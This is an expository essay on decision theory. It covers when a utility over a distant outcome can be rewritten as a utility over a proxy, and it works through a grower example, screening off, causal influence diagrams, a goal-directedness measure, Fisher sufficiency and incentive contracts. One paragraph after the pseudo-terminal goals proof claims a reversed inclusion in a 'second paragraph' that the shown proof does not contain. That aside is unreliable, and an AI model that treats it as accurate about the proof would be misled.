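# Sufficient statistics and rewriting an agent's utility over one variable as utility over another

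## Utilities, proxies and the question of equivalence

Decision theory describes an agent by its beliefs and its utility function, which assigns higher numbers to outcomes the agent prefers. The outcome the agent cares about often comes long after its action. For example, a doctor prescribes a drug today to prevent a stroke ten years from now. Other variables, such as blood pressure, lie between the action and the outcome, and sometimes one of them accounts for the action's entire effect on the outcome. Statisticians call a summary of data a sufficient statistic if it keeps all the information the data contain about some unknown quantity. When an intermediate variable plays a similar role for an agent's decisions, one can replace the utility function over the distant outcome with a utility function over the nearer variable without changing the agent's choices.

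The distal variable, T, is the distant outcome, and the proxy variable, S, is the nearer one. If an agent acts as though it wants S, and it can affect T only through S, does it want S or T, and would its behavior show which?

In an illustrative example, with invented numbers given below, a grower decides whether to irrigate a field (D). The soil is then moist or dry (S), and the harvest later is good or fails (T). Someone who sees the grower open the valve could say that the grower wants moist soil or that the grower wants a good harvest, and either description would fit what the grower did.

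Whether two utility functions are equivalent depends partly on what a preference is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) distinguishes two views. Revealed preference theory, which is popular among economists, holds that preferences merely represent choices or dispositions to choose. Most philosophers and decision theorists instead take a preference to be a judgement that explains the choices. If preferences are only dispositions to choose, two utility functions that lead to the same choices in every possible situation describe the same preferences. If they are judgements, there is a fact about whether the grower has the soil or the harvest in mind, even if we can't tell which from how the valve is set.

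MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, follow the philosopher Daniel Dennett, for whom ascribing goals to a system is justified to the extent that it helps predict the system's behaviour. By that standard, S and T are equally justified whenever they yield the same predictions. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, illustrate the difficulty with a mouse that runs towards cheese. Its goal may be the cheese itself, or the cheese may only be a means of staving off hunger. They conclude that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively, and that any such measure only indicates how well a formal model fits the system. That conclusion seems stronger than this difficulty requires. They ask whether the mouse would still go for cheese that it could only eat later, and an experimenter could find out by changing the maze.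 Whether behaviour distinguishes the two goals therefore depends on which situations the agent meets.

### Utility and expected utility

Let the grower's utility be 10 for a good harvest and 0 for a failed one. No action guarantees either outcome, so the standard rule is to compare actions by their expected utility, which is the sum of each outcome's utility times its probability.

The numbers themselves come from choices between gambles. In the encyclopedia's example, someone likes Amsterdam least, Cardiff most and Bangkok somewhere in between. Set the utility of Amsterdam at 0 and that of Cardiff at 1. If this person is indifferent between a holiday in Bangkok and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam, then Bangkok has utility 3/4. The choice of 0 and 1 was arbitrary. With Amsterdam at 1 and Cardiff at 5, Bangkok would come out at 4, and the new scale is four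 times the old one plus one. In general, if u represents an agent's preferences, so does

u′ = a·u + b, with a > 0,

and nothing else does. This is a positive affine transformation. It leaves choices alone because the expected value of a·u + b is a times the expected value of u, plus b, so whichever option came out ahead before still does. A grower with utilities 10 and 0 and a grower with utilities 110 and 100 behave identically. The sign of a matters, since a negative a would turn the best option into the worst.

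A replacement utility over a proxy has to preserve the relative spacing of the original values as well as their order. Suppose one prospect is an even gamble between utilities 2 and 4, and another is an even gamble between 0 and 5. Their expected utilities are 3 and 2.5, so the first is better. Raising the 5 to 10 keeps the four outcomes in the same order, but the second prospect now has the higher expected utility, 5 against 3. The spacing can go wrong only when there are three or more soil states, because any two numbers in the right order are a positive affine transformation of any other two in that order.

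A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions given what it observes. In the mouse example of MacDermott and colleagues, the cheese is equally likely to be on the left or the right, and the mouse sees which. A policy for the mouse gives the probability of each move for each position of the cheese. Under one of the policies they analyse, the mouse goes towards the cheese with probability 0.8. The grower observes nothing before deciding, so the grower's policy is a single number p, the probability of irrigating.

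### Conditional probability and screening off

The conditional probability of A given B, written P(A | B), is the probability that both occur divided by the probability of B. The grower's situation comes down to four such numbers:

| | |
|---|---|
| P(moist \| irrigate) = 0.9 | P(moist \| not) = 0.3 |
| P(good \| moist) = 0.8 | P(good \| dry) = 0.2 |

These give the chance of a good harvest under each action:

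P(good | irrigate) = 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74

P(good | not) = 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.38

With a good harvest worth 10, irrigating has an expected utility of 7.4 and not irrigating 3.8.

The calculation assumed that the chance of a good harvest on moist soil is 0.8 whether the moisture came from the valve or from rain. That is, P(good | moist, irrigate) = P(good | moist, not) = 0.8, and the corresponding probability for dry soil is 0.2 under either action. Irrigation and harvest are correlated overall, since the chance of a good harvest is 0.74 with irrigation and 0.38 without it. But for someone who already knows the state of the soil, learning whether the grower irrigated adds no information about the harvest. Two variables X and Y are conditionally independent given Z when P(X | Y, Z) = P(X | Z), as harvest and irrigation are here given the state of the soil.

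The philosopher Hans Reichenbach introduced the phrase "screening off" for this in a 1956 book. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Probabilistic Causation* (1997) illustrates it with a chain in which unprotected sex causes AIDS only by way of HIV infection. Among people who already have HIV, those who caught it through sex should be no more likely to develop AIDS than those who caught it some other way. Infection, the proximate cause, screens off sex, the distal cause, from AIDS. A common cause can also screen off its effects from each other. A barometer has no effect on the weather, and once the atmospheric pressure is known, its reading does not help forecast a storm. Screening off is therefore a fact about probabilities and does not by itself establish which variable causes which.

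The relevant relation here is that S screens off T from the agent's decisions. Whether it does can depend on how finely one records S. *Reichenbach's Common Cause Principle* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2020) points out that a variable with many values may screen off two others when a coarser version, which lumps some of those values together, does not. This problem does not arise in the grower example, which stipulates that moist and dry are the only two states.

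### Causal influence diagrams

A causal graph represents each variable as a node and each direct causal influence as an arrow, with no loops. An outside intervention on a variable can affect the variables downstream of it but never those upstream. Each node has a probability distribution over its values given the values of its parents, the nodes whose arrows point into it.

*Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) adds an agent to this picture by sorting the nodes into three types. Decision nodes are what the agent chooses, utility nodes are what it tries to maximise, and all other nodes are chance nodes. A decision node has no probability distribution until someone supplies a policy. The policy and the diagram together then determine the joint distribution over all the nodes, and therefore the policy's expected utility. Arrows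 into a decision node are information links, which specify what the agent knows when it chooses. In one example, a system recommends a calorie intake to improve a user's fitness. The best intake depends on physical activity, which the system cannot observe. It observes only a step count, so the only information link runs from the step count to the recommendation.

The grower's diagram is a single line:

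D → S → T → U

D is the decision, S and T are chance nodes, and U is the utility node, equal to 10 when the harvest is good and 0 when it fails. No information link enters D. Rewriting the utility over the proxy means drawing the arrow into U from S instead of T and giving U suitable new values.

*A Definition and Graphical Representation for Causality* (2013) describes a missing arrow into a chance node as an assertion of conditional independence. The diagram here has no arrow directly from D to T, so whoever draws it assumes that irrigation affects the harvest only through soil moisture. If watering also spread a leaf fungus that affected the harvest at any given soil moisture, the diagram would need an arrow from D to T as well.

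*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) includes a diagram that does have the second arrow. A recommender system chooses posts, the posts shift the user's opinions, and the number of clicks depends on both the opinions and the posts. Someone who knew the user's opinions exactly would still learn about the clicks from seeing which posts the system showed. The opinions therefore do not screen off the clicks from the decision, even though they lie on a causal path between the two.

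D-separation is a general procedure for reading such independences off a graph. In a chain like the grower's, fixing the middle node blocks the path between the two ends. When every path is blocked, the independence holds whatever probabilities one assigns to the graph. If some path stays open, the variables are dependent for some probabilities but may happen to be independent for others. The screening off is therefore guaranteed when there is no arrow from D to T, though it could still hold by numerical coincidence when there is one.

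A diagram can likewise rule out instrumental goals, which are means to utility, but it cannot show that an agent has them. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021) observe in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* that influencing a variable can be an instrumental goal only if the variable lies on a directed path from a decision to a utility node, as soil moisture does. But an arrow permits an influence without ensuring that there is one, so showing that an agent has an instrumental goal also requires the probabilities.

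### Grades of behavioural equivalence

Two utility functions are behaviourally equivalent in a given environment when they rank the available policies identically. The environment includes the probabilities that link the actions, the proxy and the distal variable, as well as the actions available to the agent. A stronger relation requires the two functions to give every policy the same expected utility, and a weaker one requires them to agree only on which policies are best.

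The differences hardly appear when there are just two actions. A grower who irrigates with probability p has an expected utility of 3.8 + 3.6p, which increases linearly with p, as does expected utility under any other utility function that strictly favours irrigating. Utility functions that agree on the best policy therefore rank all the policies the same way.

To distinguish the grades, suppose for the moment that the grower has a third action, laying a drip line, which leaves the soil moist with probability 0.6. The chance of a good harvest is then 0.56. The table gives the expected utility of each action under four utility functions, two of which include a penalty for the nuisance of the drip line.

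| Utility function | Irrigate | Drip line | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harvest: 10 if good, 0 if failed | 7.4 | 5.6 | 3.8 |
| Harvest on another scale: 1 if good, 0 if failed | 0.74 | 0.56 | 0.38 |
| Harvest (10 or 0), less 1 for the drip line | 7.4 | 4.6 | 3.8 |
| Harvest (10 or 0), less 2 for the drip line | 7.4 | 3.6 | 3.8 |

Changing the scale from 10 to 1 changes every expected utility but not the ranking. Subtracting 2 from the drip line's utility leaves irrigation on top but moves the drip line to last place. A grower with this penalty and one without it would both irrigate when choosing from the full list, so an onlooker who saw only those choices couldn't tell them apart. If the main valve broke, the grower without the penalty would lay the drip line and the other would do nothing.

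Charging 1 leaves the three actions in the same order as for the harvest alone, but the two utility functions rank some randomised policies differently. A coin toss between irrigating and doing neither has an expected utility of 5.6 under both functions. The coin toss is therefore as good as the drip line for a grower who cares only about the harvest, and better for the one who minds the nuisance. When an agent makes a single decision and may randomise freely, two utility functions rank all policies alike only if the expected utilities under one are a positive affine transformation of those under the other, so equal ranking and equal expected utility then differ only in the choice of scale.

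Inverse reinforcement learning tries to infer an agent's objective from its actions, often as a reward function, which assigns a number to each step the agent takes rather than to a final outcome. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, note that reward functions that order policies the same way always have the same optimal policies, but those with the same optimal policies can order other policies differently. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) proves that even an optimal policy that mixes over all the optimal actions determines the reward function only up to changes that preserve optimality. Observing an agent that always acts optimally is therefore evidence only about the weakest grade of equivalence, which is having the same optimal policies.

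Skalse and Abate define both of their relations relative to particular transition probabilities, the chances that a given action leads from one state to another. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020) uses a much stricter relation, under which equivalent reward functions have the same optimal policies for all transition probabilities and all starting conditions. A utility over soil and a utility over harvests could not be equivalent in this sense. If wet soil rotted the crop, a grower who valued moist soil for its own sake would keep irrigating, while one who valued the harvest and knew about the rot would not.

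## How a utility over an outcome becomes a utility over a proxy

To replace the grower's utility over harvests with a utility over soil, give each soil state the average utility of the harvests that follow it. If U_T is the original utility over the distal variable, the rewritten utility over the proxy is

U_S(s) = Σ_t P(t | s) U_T(t).

This is the expected utility of the harvest given the soil state s. With a good harvest worth 10 and a failed one worth 0, the two soil states come out at

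U_S(moist) = 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8

U_S(dry) = 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 0 = 2

We can also evaluate the two actions by the soil alone. Irrigating leaves the soil moist with probability 0.9, so its expected utility is 0.9 × 8 + 0.1 × 2 = 7.4. Not irrigating gives 0.3 × 8 + 0.7 × 2 = 3.8. These are the same expected utilities we got from the harvest.

### Why the two expected utilities always agree

The agreement does not depend on the numbers chosen. The proof below follows the one MacDermott and colleagues give in an appendix. Let π be any policy, and let a subscript π mark a probability that may depend on the policy.

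| | | |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | E_π[U_T] = Σ_t P_π(t) U_T(t) | definition of expected utility |
| 2 | = Σ_s P_π(s) Σ_t P_π(t \| s) U_T(t) | sort the outcomes by the value of S |
| 3 | = Σ_s P_π(s) Σ_t P(t \| s) U_T(t) | **screening off** |
| 4 | = Σ_s P_π(s) U_S(s) | definition of U_S |
| 5 | = E_π[U_S] | definition of expected utility |

Only line 3 needs an assumption about the world. It removes the subscript from P_π(t | s), which is valid only if the chance of a good harvest on moist soil is the same whatever policy the grower follows.

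The policy affects how the soil came to be moist. A grower who irrigates half the time has moist soil with probability 0.60, and the valve was open in three quarters of those cases. For a grower who irrigates one time in ten, the valve was open in only a quarter of the moist cases. The chance of a good harvest on moist soil is an average over the watered and rain-fed cases, which the two growers weight differently. Because the chance is 0.8 in both kinds of case, the average is 0.8 for both growers. If watering also spread a leaf fungus, the average would change with the policy, and moist soil would have no single value.

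The two utility functions therefore give every policy the same expected utility, which is a stronger condition than behavioural equivalence. A change of scale in the harvest utilities also carries over to the soil utilities. If a grower values the two harvests at 110 and 100, the soil utilities are 108 and 102, each 100 more than the old values of 8 and 2.

Rewriting the utility function does not preserve the spread of utilities. The grower's utility is 10 or 0 when measured by the harvest, but 8 or 2 when measured by the soil. An agent that wanted both high average utility and low variance could therefore rank policies differently under the two functions. Expected utility theory does not allow for this separate dislike of variance, because the utilities assigned to harvests already reflect any caution about risk.

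Decision analysts knew this operation long before anyone applied it to questions about an agent's goals. *Evaluating Influence Diagrams* (Shachter, 1986) developed an algorithm that finds the optimal policy for any well-formed influence diagram, and *Intelligent Probabilistic Inference* (Shachter, 2013) describes the steps for simplifying a diagram. To delete a node, one reverses each arrow leaving it, using Bayes' theorem to recompute the probabilities, until nothing depends on the node. If only one arrow leaves the node, taking a conditional expectation is enough. In the grower's diagram, D → S → T → U, the only arrow out of T leads to U. Deleting T means averaging U over the harvests for each soil state and then drawing an arrow from S to U, which rewrites the utility over T as a utility over S. *Value of Evidence on Influence Diagrams* (2013) calls this step "chance node removal" and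 lists it among three standard operations. Decision analysts use it to compute the best decision, which doesn't require them to say whether the decision maker really wants S or T.

*Decision Making with Interval Influence Diagrams* (2013) proves that the operation also works when an analyst knows the probabilities only to within bounds. The highest possible value comes from giving the best outcome as much probability as the bounds allow, and the lowest from doing the same for the worst outcome. Suppose the chance of a good harvest is between 0.7 and 0.9 on moist soil and between 0.1 and 0.3 on dry soil. Then moist soil has a utility between 7 and 9, and dry soil between 1 and 3. Irrigating has a utility between 6.4 and 8.4, and not irrigating between 2.8 and 4.8, so this grower should irrigate even without knowing the exact soil utilities.

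### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

MacDermott and colleagues use the construction to prove a theorem about which goals an observer can ascribe to a system. The theorem concerns a measure they call maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), which is roughly how much better one can predict a system's decisions by assuming it pursues some utility function than by assuming it acts at random.

That requires a model of how a system pursuing a given utility function would behave. Assuming perfect choices would be too strict, since a clumsy mouse may still be after the cheese. MacDermott and colleagues instead consider every level of expected utility that some policy attains. At each level, they take the policy with the highest entropy, that is, the most random policy that does exactly that well. The idea is to assume nothing about the system beyond its goal and its degree of success. For a single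 decision made without observations, these policies have the form

π_β(d) = exp(β · E[U | d]) / Σ_d′ exp(β · E[U | d′]).

β is a rationality parameter. At β = 0 all actions are equally likely, and as β grows the system chooses the best action more reliably. A negative β describes a system that favours bad actions. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that economists derive the same formula by assuming that people always pick the option they like best, and that their liking for each option includes a random shock, drawn from an extreme value distribution, that the observer can't see.

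The second step is to score the predictions. If there are n actions, the MEG of a policy π with respect to U is

MEG_U(π) = max_β Σ_d π(d) [log π_β(d) − log(1/n)],

where the logarithms are natural and β may also be plus or minus infinity. The first term in the bracket is the log probability that the model gave to the action taken, and the second is what blind guessing would have given it. For a system that makes observations, one averages over them, and for a system that makes several decisions, one adds up the terms.

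Suppose the mouse goes towards the cheese with probability 0.8, and the cheese has a utility of +1 and its absence −1. The best-fitting β is log 2, at which the model also assigns probability 0.8 to going towards the cheese. The average log probability of the mouse's moves is then −0.50, compared with −0.69 for a coin toss, so the MEG is 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum with two options, and so does a mouse that always runs away from it, because β can be negative. In this sense, MEG measures how far the cheese explains the behaviour, whether the mouse seeks it or avoids it.

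Letting β vary also removes the effect of scale. With β fixed at 1, the average log probability for the mouse that always gets the cheese would be −0.13 under utilities of +1 and −1, and −0.018 under utilities of +2 and −2. The two scales represent the same preferences, so the measure should give both the same value. When β can vary, doubling the utilities halves the best β and leaves the predictions unchanged.

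An observer can often guess which variable a system cares about but not which values of it the system prefers. MacDermott and colleagues therefore define MEG with respect to a variable T, written MEG_T, as the highest MEG that any utility function over T achieves. When T has only two values, there are only three cases to check, because the scale and starting point of a utility function don't matter. The mouse can prefer the cheese, prefer its absence, or be indifferent.

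### The pseudo-terminal goals theorem

A terminal goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, as opposed to a means to something else. The theorem of MacDermott and colleagues concerns means that look like terminal goals from the outside. If S separates the decisions D from T in the causal graph, by the d-separation rule, then

MEG_T(D) ≤ MEG_S(D).

An observer who explains the agent's decisions by S can do at least as well as one who explains them by T.

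The five lines above are most of the proof. When a utility function over T is rewritten over S, every policy keeps the same expected utility. The policies that attain a given level are therefore the same under both functions, and so is the most random policy among them. This means that any model of behaviour built from a utility over T can also be built from a utility over S. MEG_S is the maximum over all models built from S, which include all those built from T, so MEG_S is at least as large as MEG_T.

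The proof correctly states at the start that the set of models for T is a subset of the set for S, and the argument establishes this, but the inclusion printed at the end of the second paragraph is reversed. Taken literally, it would make MEG_S the smaller quantity and contradict the theorem. The error does not affect the theorem.

MacDermott and colleagues illustrate the result with a mouse that moves twice, each time after smelling which direction the cheese is in. The state after the second move, which consists of the positions of the mouse and the cheese, blocks every path from the two moves to the final utility. The mouse must therefore appear at least as goal-directed towards that state as towards the utility. MacDermott and colleagues conclude that finding evidence of goal-directedness does not require looking arbitrarily far ahead, since an agent directed at next week is also directed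 at tomorrow. This requires a complete enough description of tomorrow. If the description includes only the weather, an agent saving for a holiday next week may appear to have no goal.

A variable that lies on the path to the goal, as the opinions of the recommender system's users do, is not necessarily a proxy either. Suppose the mouse makes one move and always gets the cheese. Its move leads to the cheese through its final position, which is on the left half the time and on the right half the time. A utility function over its position alone predicts its moves no better than a coin toss. MEG is 0 for the position and 0.69 for the cheese, the reverse of the theorem's ordering. The position fails as a proxy because the probability of getting the cheese, given that the mouse ends up on the left, depends on the mouse's policy.

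### Why the reverse rewriting can fail

Every utility over T has a counterpart over S, but a utility over S may have no counterpart over T. Let the soil now have three possible states, with these chances of a good harvest:

| Soil | P(good \| soil) | U_S if a good harvest is worth 10 | U_S if a failed harvest is worth 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | 0.2 | 2 | 8 |
| Moist | 0.8 | 8 | 2 |
| Flooded | 0.3 | 3 | 7 |

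The last column shows the utilities of somebody who wants the crop to fail, perhaps a rival. In both columns, the value of flooded soil is between the values of dry and moist soil. This is true whenever a good harvest and a failed one have different utilities. If a good harvest is worth g and a failed one f, a soil state is worth f + (g − f) × P(good | soil). The probability of a good harvest is 0.2 for dry soil, 0.3 for flooded and 0.8 for moist, so the value of flooded soil is always one sixth of the way from the value of dry soil to that of moist soil.

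A grower can coherently prefer flooded soil to dry or moist soil. The grower could, for example, assign utility 0 to dry, 0 to moist and 1 to flooded, and act on those utilities. But no utility over harvests reproduces them. The nearest candidate is complete indifference between harvests, which makes all three soil states equally good, so flooded soil only ties for best.

The difference appears in MEG if the grower has enough control over the soil. Suppose the grower can leave the valve closed, irrigate, or open a sluice that floods the field, and each action produces one soil state for certain. The two measures for four possible growers are as follows.

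| Grower's policy | MEG over the harvest | MEG over the soil |
|---|---|---|
| Always irrigates | 1.099 | 1.099 |
| Always leaves the field dry | 1.099 | 1.099 |
| Always floods the field | 0.155 | 1.099 |
| Irrigates 80% of the time, does each of the others 10% | 0.456 | 0.460 |

The highest possible score is log 3, or 1.099. The first grower always maximises the harvest and the second always minimises it, so both reach the highest score whether the utility is over the harvest or the soil. For the third grower, the best-fitting utility over the harvest has β about −0.27, which describes someone who weakly prefers a smaller harvest. Under this model, the grower would flood the field 39% of the time and leave it dry 51% of the time. This is a poor description of the third grower, who floods it every time. A utility over soil that favours flooding describes the same grower exactly.

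The fourth grower usually does the sensible thing, and the two explanations fit almost equally well. They differ in how well they fit the grower's mistakes. Flooding harms the harvest slightly less than drought, so a grower who values the harvest but sometimes makes mistakes should flood the field a little more often than leave it dry, about 12% of the time against 8% at the best-fitting β. This grower does both equally often. A utility over soil can fit that equal split, but an observer would need a long record of the grower's choices to notice it.

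The reverse rewriting fails here because a utility over harvests has only two numbers, and two numbers can't produce every possible set of three utilities for the soil states. If the soil can only be moist or dry, both utilities have two numbers and the reverse rewriting can work. A grower who values moist soil at 1 and dry soil at 0, supposedly for their own sake, has the same expected utility under every policy as one who values a good harvest at 4/3 and a failed one at −1/3. Whether a utility over S has a counterpart over T therefore depends on how many values each variable has and on the probabilities of T given S. The forward rewriting works whatever these are, as long as S screens off T.

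When the outcome has more values than the proxy, several utilities over T can collapse into one over S. Return to two soil states and let the harvest be good, fair or failed, with these probabilities:

| | Good | Fair | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moist soil | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Dry soil | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.7 |

One grower values the three harvests at 10, 5 and 0. Another values them at 11, 1 and 1, and so regards a fair harvest as no better than a failed one. Moist soil is worth 7 and dry soil 2 to both growers, so they will agree about every policy as long as they can affect the harvest only through the soil. This also means that nobody could work out how much a grower values a fair harvest from the grower's soil utility alone, even if they knew it exactly.

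### Utilities over the actions themselves

Nothing stops the rewriting at the soil. One can apply it again and give each action the average utility of the soil states that follow it:

U_D(d) = Σ_s P(s | d) U_S(s).

Irrigating gets a utility of 7.4 and not irrigating gets 3.8. These are the expected utilities from before, but one can now read them as the preferences of a grower who values irrigating for its own sake and doesn't care about soil or crops.

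At this point the description fits any system. If a system always takes the same action, a utility function can give that action 1 and every other action 0. If the system responds to observations, the same construction works with a utility function over pairs of observation and action. MacDermott and colleagues accept that, with a rich enough class of utility functions, every deterministic policy has the maximum MEG, their measure of goal-directedness, with respect to its own actions. They conclude that measuring how goal-directed a language model is towards the text it outputs would reveal little. Their remedy is to measure goal-directedness towards variables other than the system's own actions, and they mention penalising complicated utility functions as an alternative.

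In *Optimization at a Distance*, a post on the forum LessWrong, johnswentworth (2022) made a similar restriction part of the definition of an agent. One can describe a rock as wanting to do whatever it does, but he considers this a poor reason to call it an agent. He proposes counting only systems that optimise things far away from themselves, where "far" means that many layers of causes lie in between. Someone planning a party qualifies because many causal steps separate their phone calls from the party.

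If an agent optimises a distant variable, we can carry its expected utility back layer by layer until it becomes a utility over the agent's actions, so optimising at a distance would seem to be nothing special. This is an obvious objection, and johnswentworth reports that he raised it himself when Adam Shimi first suggested to him that optimisation far away might matter. He answers that optimising something far away always amounts to optimising something nearby, but the converse need not hold. He calls nearby optimisation "a trivial condition which matches basically any system".

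He acknowledges that this removes an objection but does not prove that some systems optimise at a distance and others do not. In the comments, Shimi suggested that there seem to be more ways to optimise what is nearby than to optimise one specific thing far away. The soil example is a small case of this, since a utility function over the soil has three values to choose and one over the harvest has only two. But the example rules out only the harvest as a distant goal. The grower who always floods the field is neither maximising nor minimising the wheat harvest, but might still be trying to attract ducks. Showing that this grower has no distant goal would require checking every variable downstream of the soil.

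## Which proxies carry enough information

The rewriting works only if the probability of each outcome, given the proxy, is the same under every policy the agent could follow. Statisticians have used a condition of this form for a century to determine when they can discard data without losing anything they need.

### Fisher's sufficiency

In *On the Mathematical Foundations of Theoretical Statistics*, Ronald Fisher (1922) described the purpose of statistical methods as the reduction of data, which means replacing many observations with a few numbers that keep as much of the relevant information as possible. A parameter is an unknown quantity that one wants to learn about from a sample, and a statistic is any number calculated from that sample. A statistic is sufficient for a parameter if no other statistic from the same sample adds any information about the parameter.

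Fisher's example was estimating the spread of a normal population, either from the average size of the deviations from the mean or from the average of their squares. Both methods give the right answer when applied to the whole population, but the first needs about 14% more observations to be as accurate as the second. The second uses all the information in the sample about the spread.

As a simpler example, suppose someone tosses a bent coin ten times and gets seven heads. The 120 possible orders of seven heads and three tails are equally likely however bent the coin is. Once we know the number of heads, the order therefore gives no more information about the coin, so the number of heads is a sufficient statistic.

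Fisher put the condition mathematically. If S is sufficient for a parameter θ and T is any other statistic, the distribution of T given S does not involve θ. The Fisher–Neyman factorisation theorem provides an equivalent test that is often easier to apply. S is sufficient if the probability of the data splits into two factors,

P_θ(data) = g_θ(S) · h(data),

so that θ appears only in the first factor, which depends on the data only through S. If the coin lands heads with probability θ, any particular sequence with seven heads has probability θ⁷(1 − θ)³. This depends on the sequence only through the number of heads, so h is simply 1.

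### The policy as the parameter

To apply this to the grower, let the data be the state of the soil and the harvest in one season, and let the unknown parameter be the grower's policy π. The soil is sufficient for the policy if

P_π(s, t) = g_π(s) h(s, t).

The probability of t given s is P_π(s, t) divided by its sum over all values of t. The factor g_π(s) appears in both and cancels, leaving

P_π(t | s) = h(s, t) / Σ_t′ h(s, t′).

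This expression does not depend on the policy, as the rewriting requires. Conversely, if P(t | s) is the same under every policy, the factorisation holds with g_π(s) = P_π(s) and h(s, t) = P(t | s).

The grower's numbers show what this means in practice:

| Soil and harvest | Probability if the grower irrigates | Probability if not | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moist, good | 0.72 | 0.24 | 3 |
| Moist, failed | 0.18 | 0.06 | 3 |
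| Dry, good | 0.02 | 0.14 | 1/7 |
| Dry, failed | 0.08 | 0.56 | 1/7 |

The last column measures how strongly each observation favours the hypothesis that the grower irrigated. Moist soil favours it by 3 to 1 whether or not the harvest was good. But after a good harvest, the ratio is 3 if the soil was moist and 1/7 if it was dry. The soil is therefore sufficient for the policy, and the harvest is not.

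If the grower observes nothing, it makes no difference whether we treat the policy or the action as the parameter. Always irrigating and never irrigating are both policies, and every other policy is a mixture of the two. The distinction matters once the grower can respond to information.

### Incentive contracts

Economists arrived at the same condition from a different problem. In *Moral hazard and observability*, Holmstrom (1979) considers an employer who cannot see how hard a worker works. The employer sees the payoff x, which depends on effort and luck, and may also see another signal y. The worker dislikes effort and risk. Holmstrom asks whether the worker's pay should depend on y as well as x.

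Holmstrom's answer is that y has no value exactly when x is a sufficient statistic for the pair (x, y), with the worker's effort a as the parameter. In the letters used above, the condition is

f(x, y; a) = g_a(x) h(x, y),

where f is the joint probability or density of the payoff and the signal.

Half of the proof uses the rewriting from the previous section. Suppose the condition holds and a contract bases pay on both x and y. For each payoff x, the worker's utility from pay, averaged over the values of y that can accompany x, does not depend on effort, because h does not involve a. The employer can therefore replace the varying pay at each x with a fixed wage that gives the same average utility. The worker's expected utility is unchanged at every level of effort, so the worker works just as hard. Because the worker dislikes risk, the fixed wage costs the employer no more on average than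 the varying pay did.

The other half shows that if the condition fails, some contract that uses y makes both parties strictly better off, however noisy y is. The best contract sets bonuses and penalties according to how strongly the results suggest that the worker's effort differed from what the employer expected. For example, if a natural disaster destroys a sharecropper's crop, the empty field is not evidence of laziness, and Holmstrom concludes that the sharecropper should not be held responsible for it. Although the sharecropper has no influence on disasters, news of one is informative about effort because it changes what the employer can infer from the crop.

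Chaigneau, Edmans and Gottlieb report that this informativeness principle is widely believed to be the most robust result in the moral hazard literature. Holmstrom derives it by replacing the worker's choice of effort with a first-order condition, the condition that a small change in effort brings the worker no gain. *The informativeness principle without the first-order approach* shows that where this replacement is invalid, the second half of the principle can fail, because an informative signal can be worthless. The argument about the fixed wage doesn't rely on the first-order condition, so the first half, which corresponds to the rewriting, is unaffected.

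### Sufficiency for every decision

Whether information is useful usually depends on what one wants to do with it. *Comparison of Experiments* (Blackwell, 1951) examines a way to compare two experiments that doesn't depend on how the results will be used. A risk function specifies how bad each mistake is. One experiment is more informative than another if, for every risk function, any risk attainable with the second is also attainable with the first.

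A second criterion does not involve decisions. *Comparison of Sequential Experiments* explains that one experiment is sufficient for another if someone who doesn't know the parameter can reproduce the second experiment's results by observing the first and then randomising. Blackwell (1953), in *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments*, gave a new proof that the two criteria are equivalent and extended it to experiments with infinitely many outcomes.

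The soil passes this test. Someone who sees only the soil can imitate the harvest by spinning a wheel that comes up "good" 80% of the time if the soil is moist and 20% of the time if it is dry. Under every policy, these imitation harvests are good exactly as often as the real ones. An inspector who initially thinks the grower is equally likely to have irrigated or not would guess correctly 80% of the time from the soil, 68% from the harvest, and 80% from both. By Blackwell's result, the soil is also at least as useful as the harvest for any other decision, such as how large a fine to impose for wasting water.

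The same wheel can be used to rewrite any utility function over harvests, because U_S is the average utility of the imitation harvests. Blackwell's criterion is slightly weaker than screening off. It requires the imitation harvests to be good as often as the real ones under each policy, but not to be related to the soil in the same way.

### When the action has another route to the outcome

The leaf fungus makes soil moisture an incomplete proxy. Suppose it infects half of all irrigated fields and no others, and destroys the crop wherever it appears. On moist soil, the chance of a good harvest is then 0.4 after irrigation and 0.8 after rain. Moist soil is worth 5 to a grower who irrigates half the time and 7 to one who irrigates one year in ten.

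The expected utility of irrigating is now 3.7, compared with 3.8 for leaving the valve closed. An agent that still valued moist soil at 8 and dry soil at 2 would irrigate, because it would compute 7.4 for irrigating. The loss is only 0.1 here, but it would be larger if the fungus were more common.

The proxy works again if it includes the variable on the other route, because the soil and the leaves together screen off the harvest from the decision. Any infected field is worth 0, while a healthy field is worth 8 if moist and 2 if dry.

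### When the agent knows something that affects the outcome

The second kind of failure can occur even if the action affects the outcome only through the proxy. Suppose there is no fungus, but frost kills the crop in half of all years. The grower knows in advance which years these will be from an accurate forecast. Frost does not affect the soil.

We can compare a grower who irrigates only in frost-free years with one who irrigates only in frost years. The table gives the probability of each combination of soil and weather, and its bottom row gives the expected utility of the resulting harvest.

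| | Moist, no frost | Dry, no frost | Moist, frost | Dry, frost | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irrigates only in frost-free years | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.35 | 3.7 |
| Irrigates only in frost years | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 1.9 |
| Worth of the combination | 8 | 2 | 0 | 0 | |

Both growers have moist soil with probability 0.6. Any utility function over moisture alone gives them the same expected utility, 0.6 U(moist) + 0.4 U(dry). But one policy is worth nearly twice as much as the other, so no such function can rank the policies correctly. This happens because moist soil leads to a good harvest with probability 0.6 under the first policy and 0.2 under the second.

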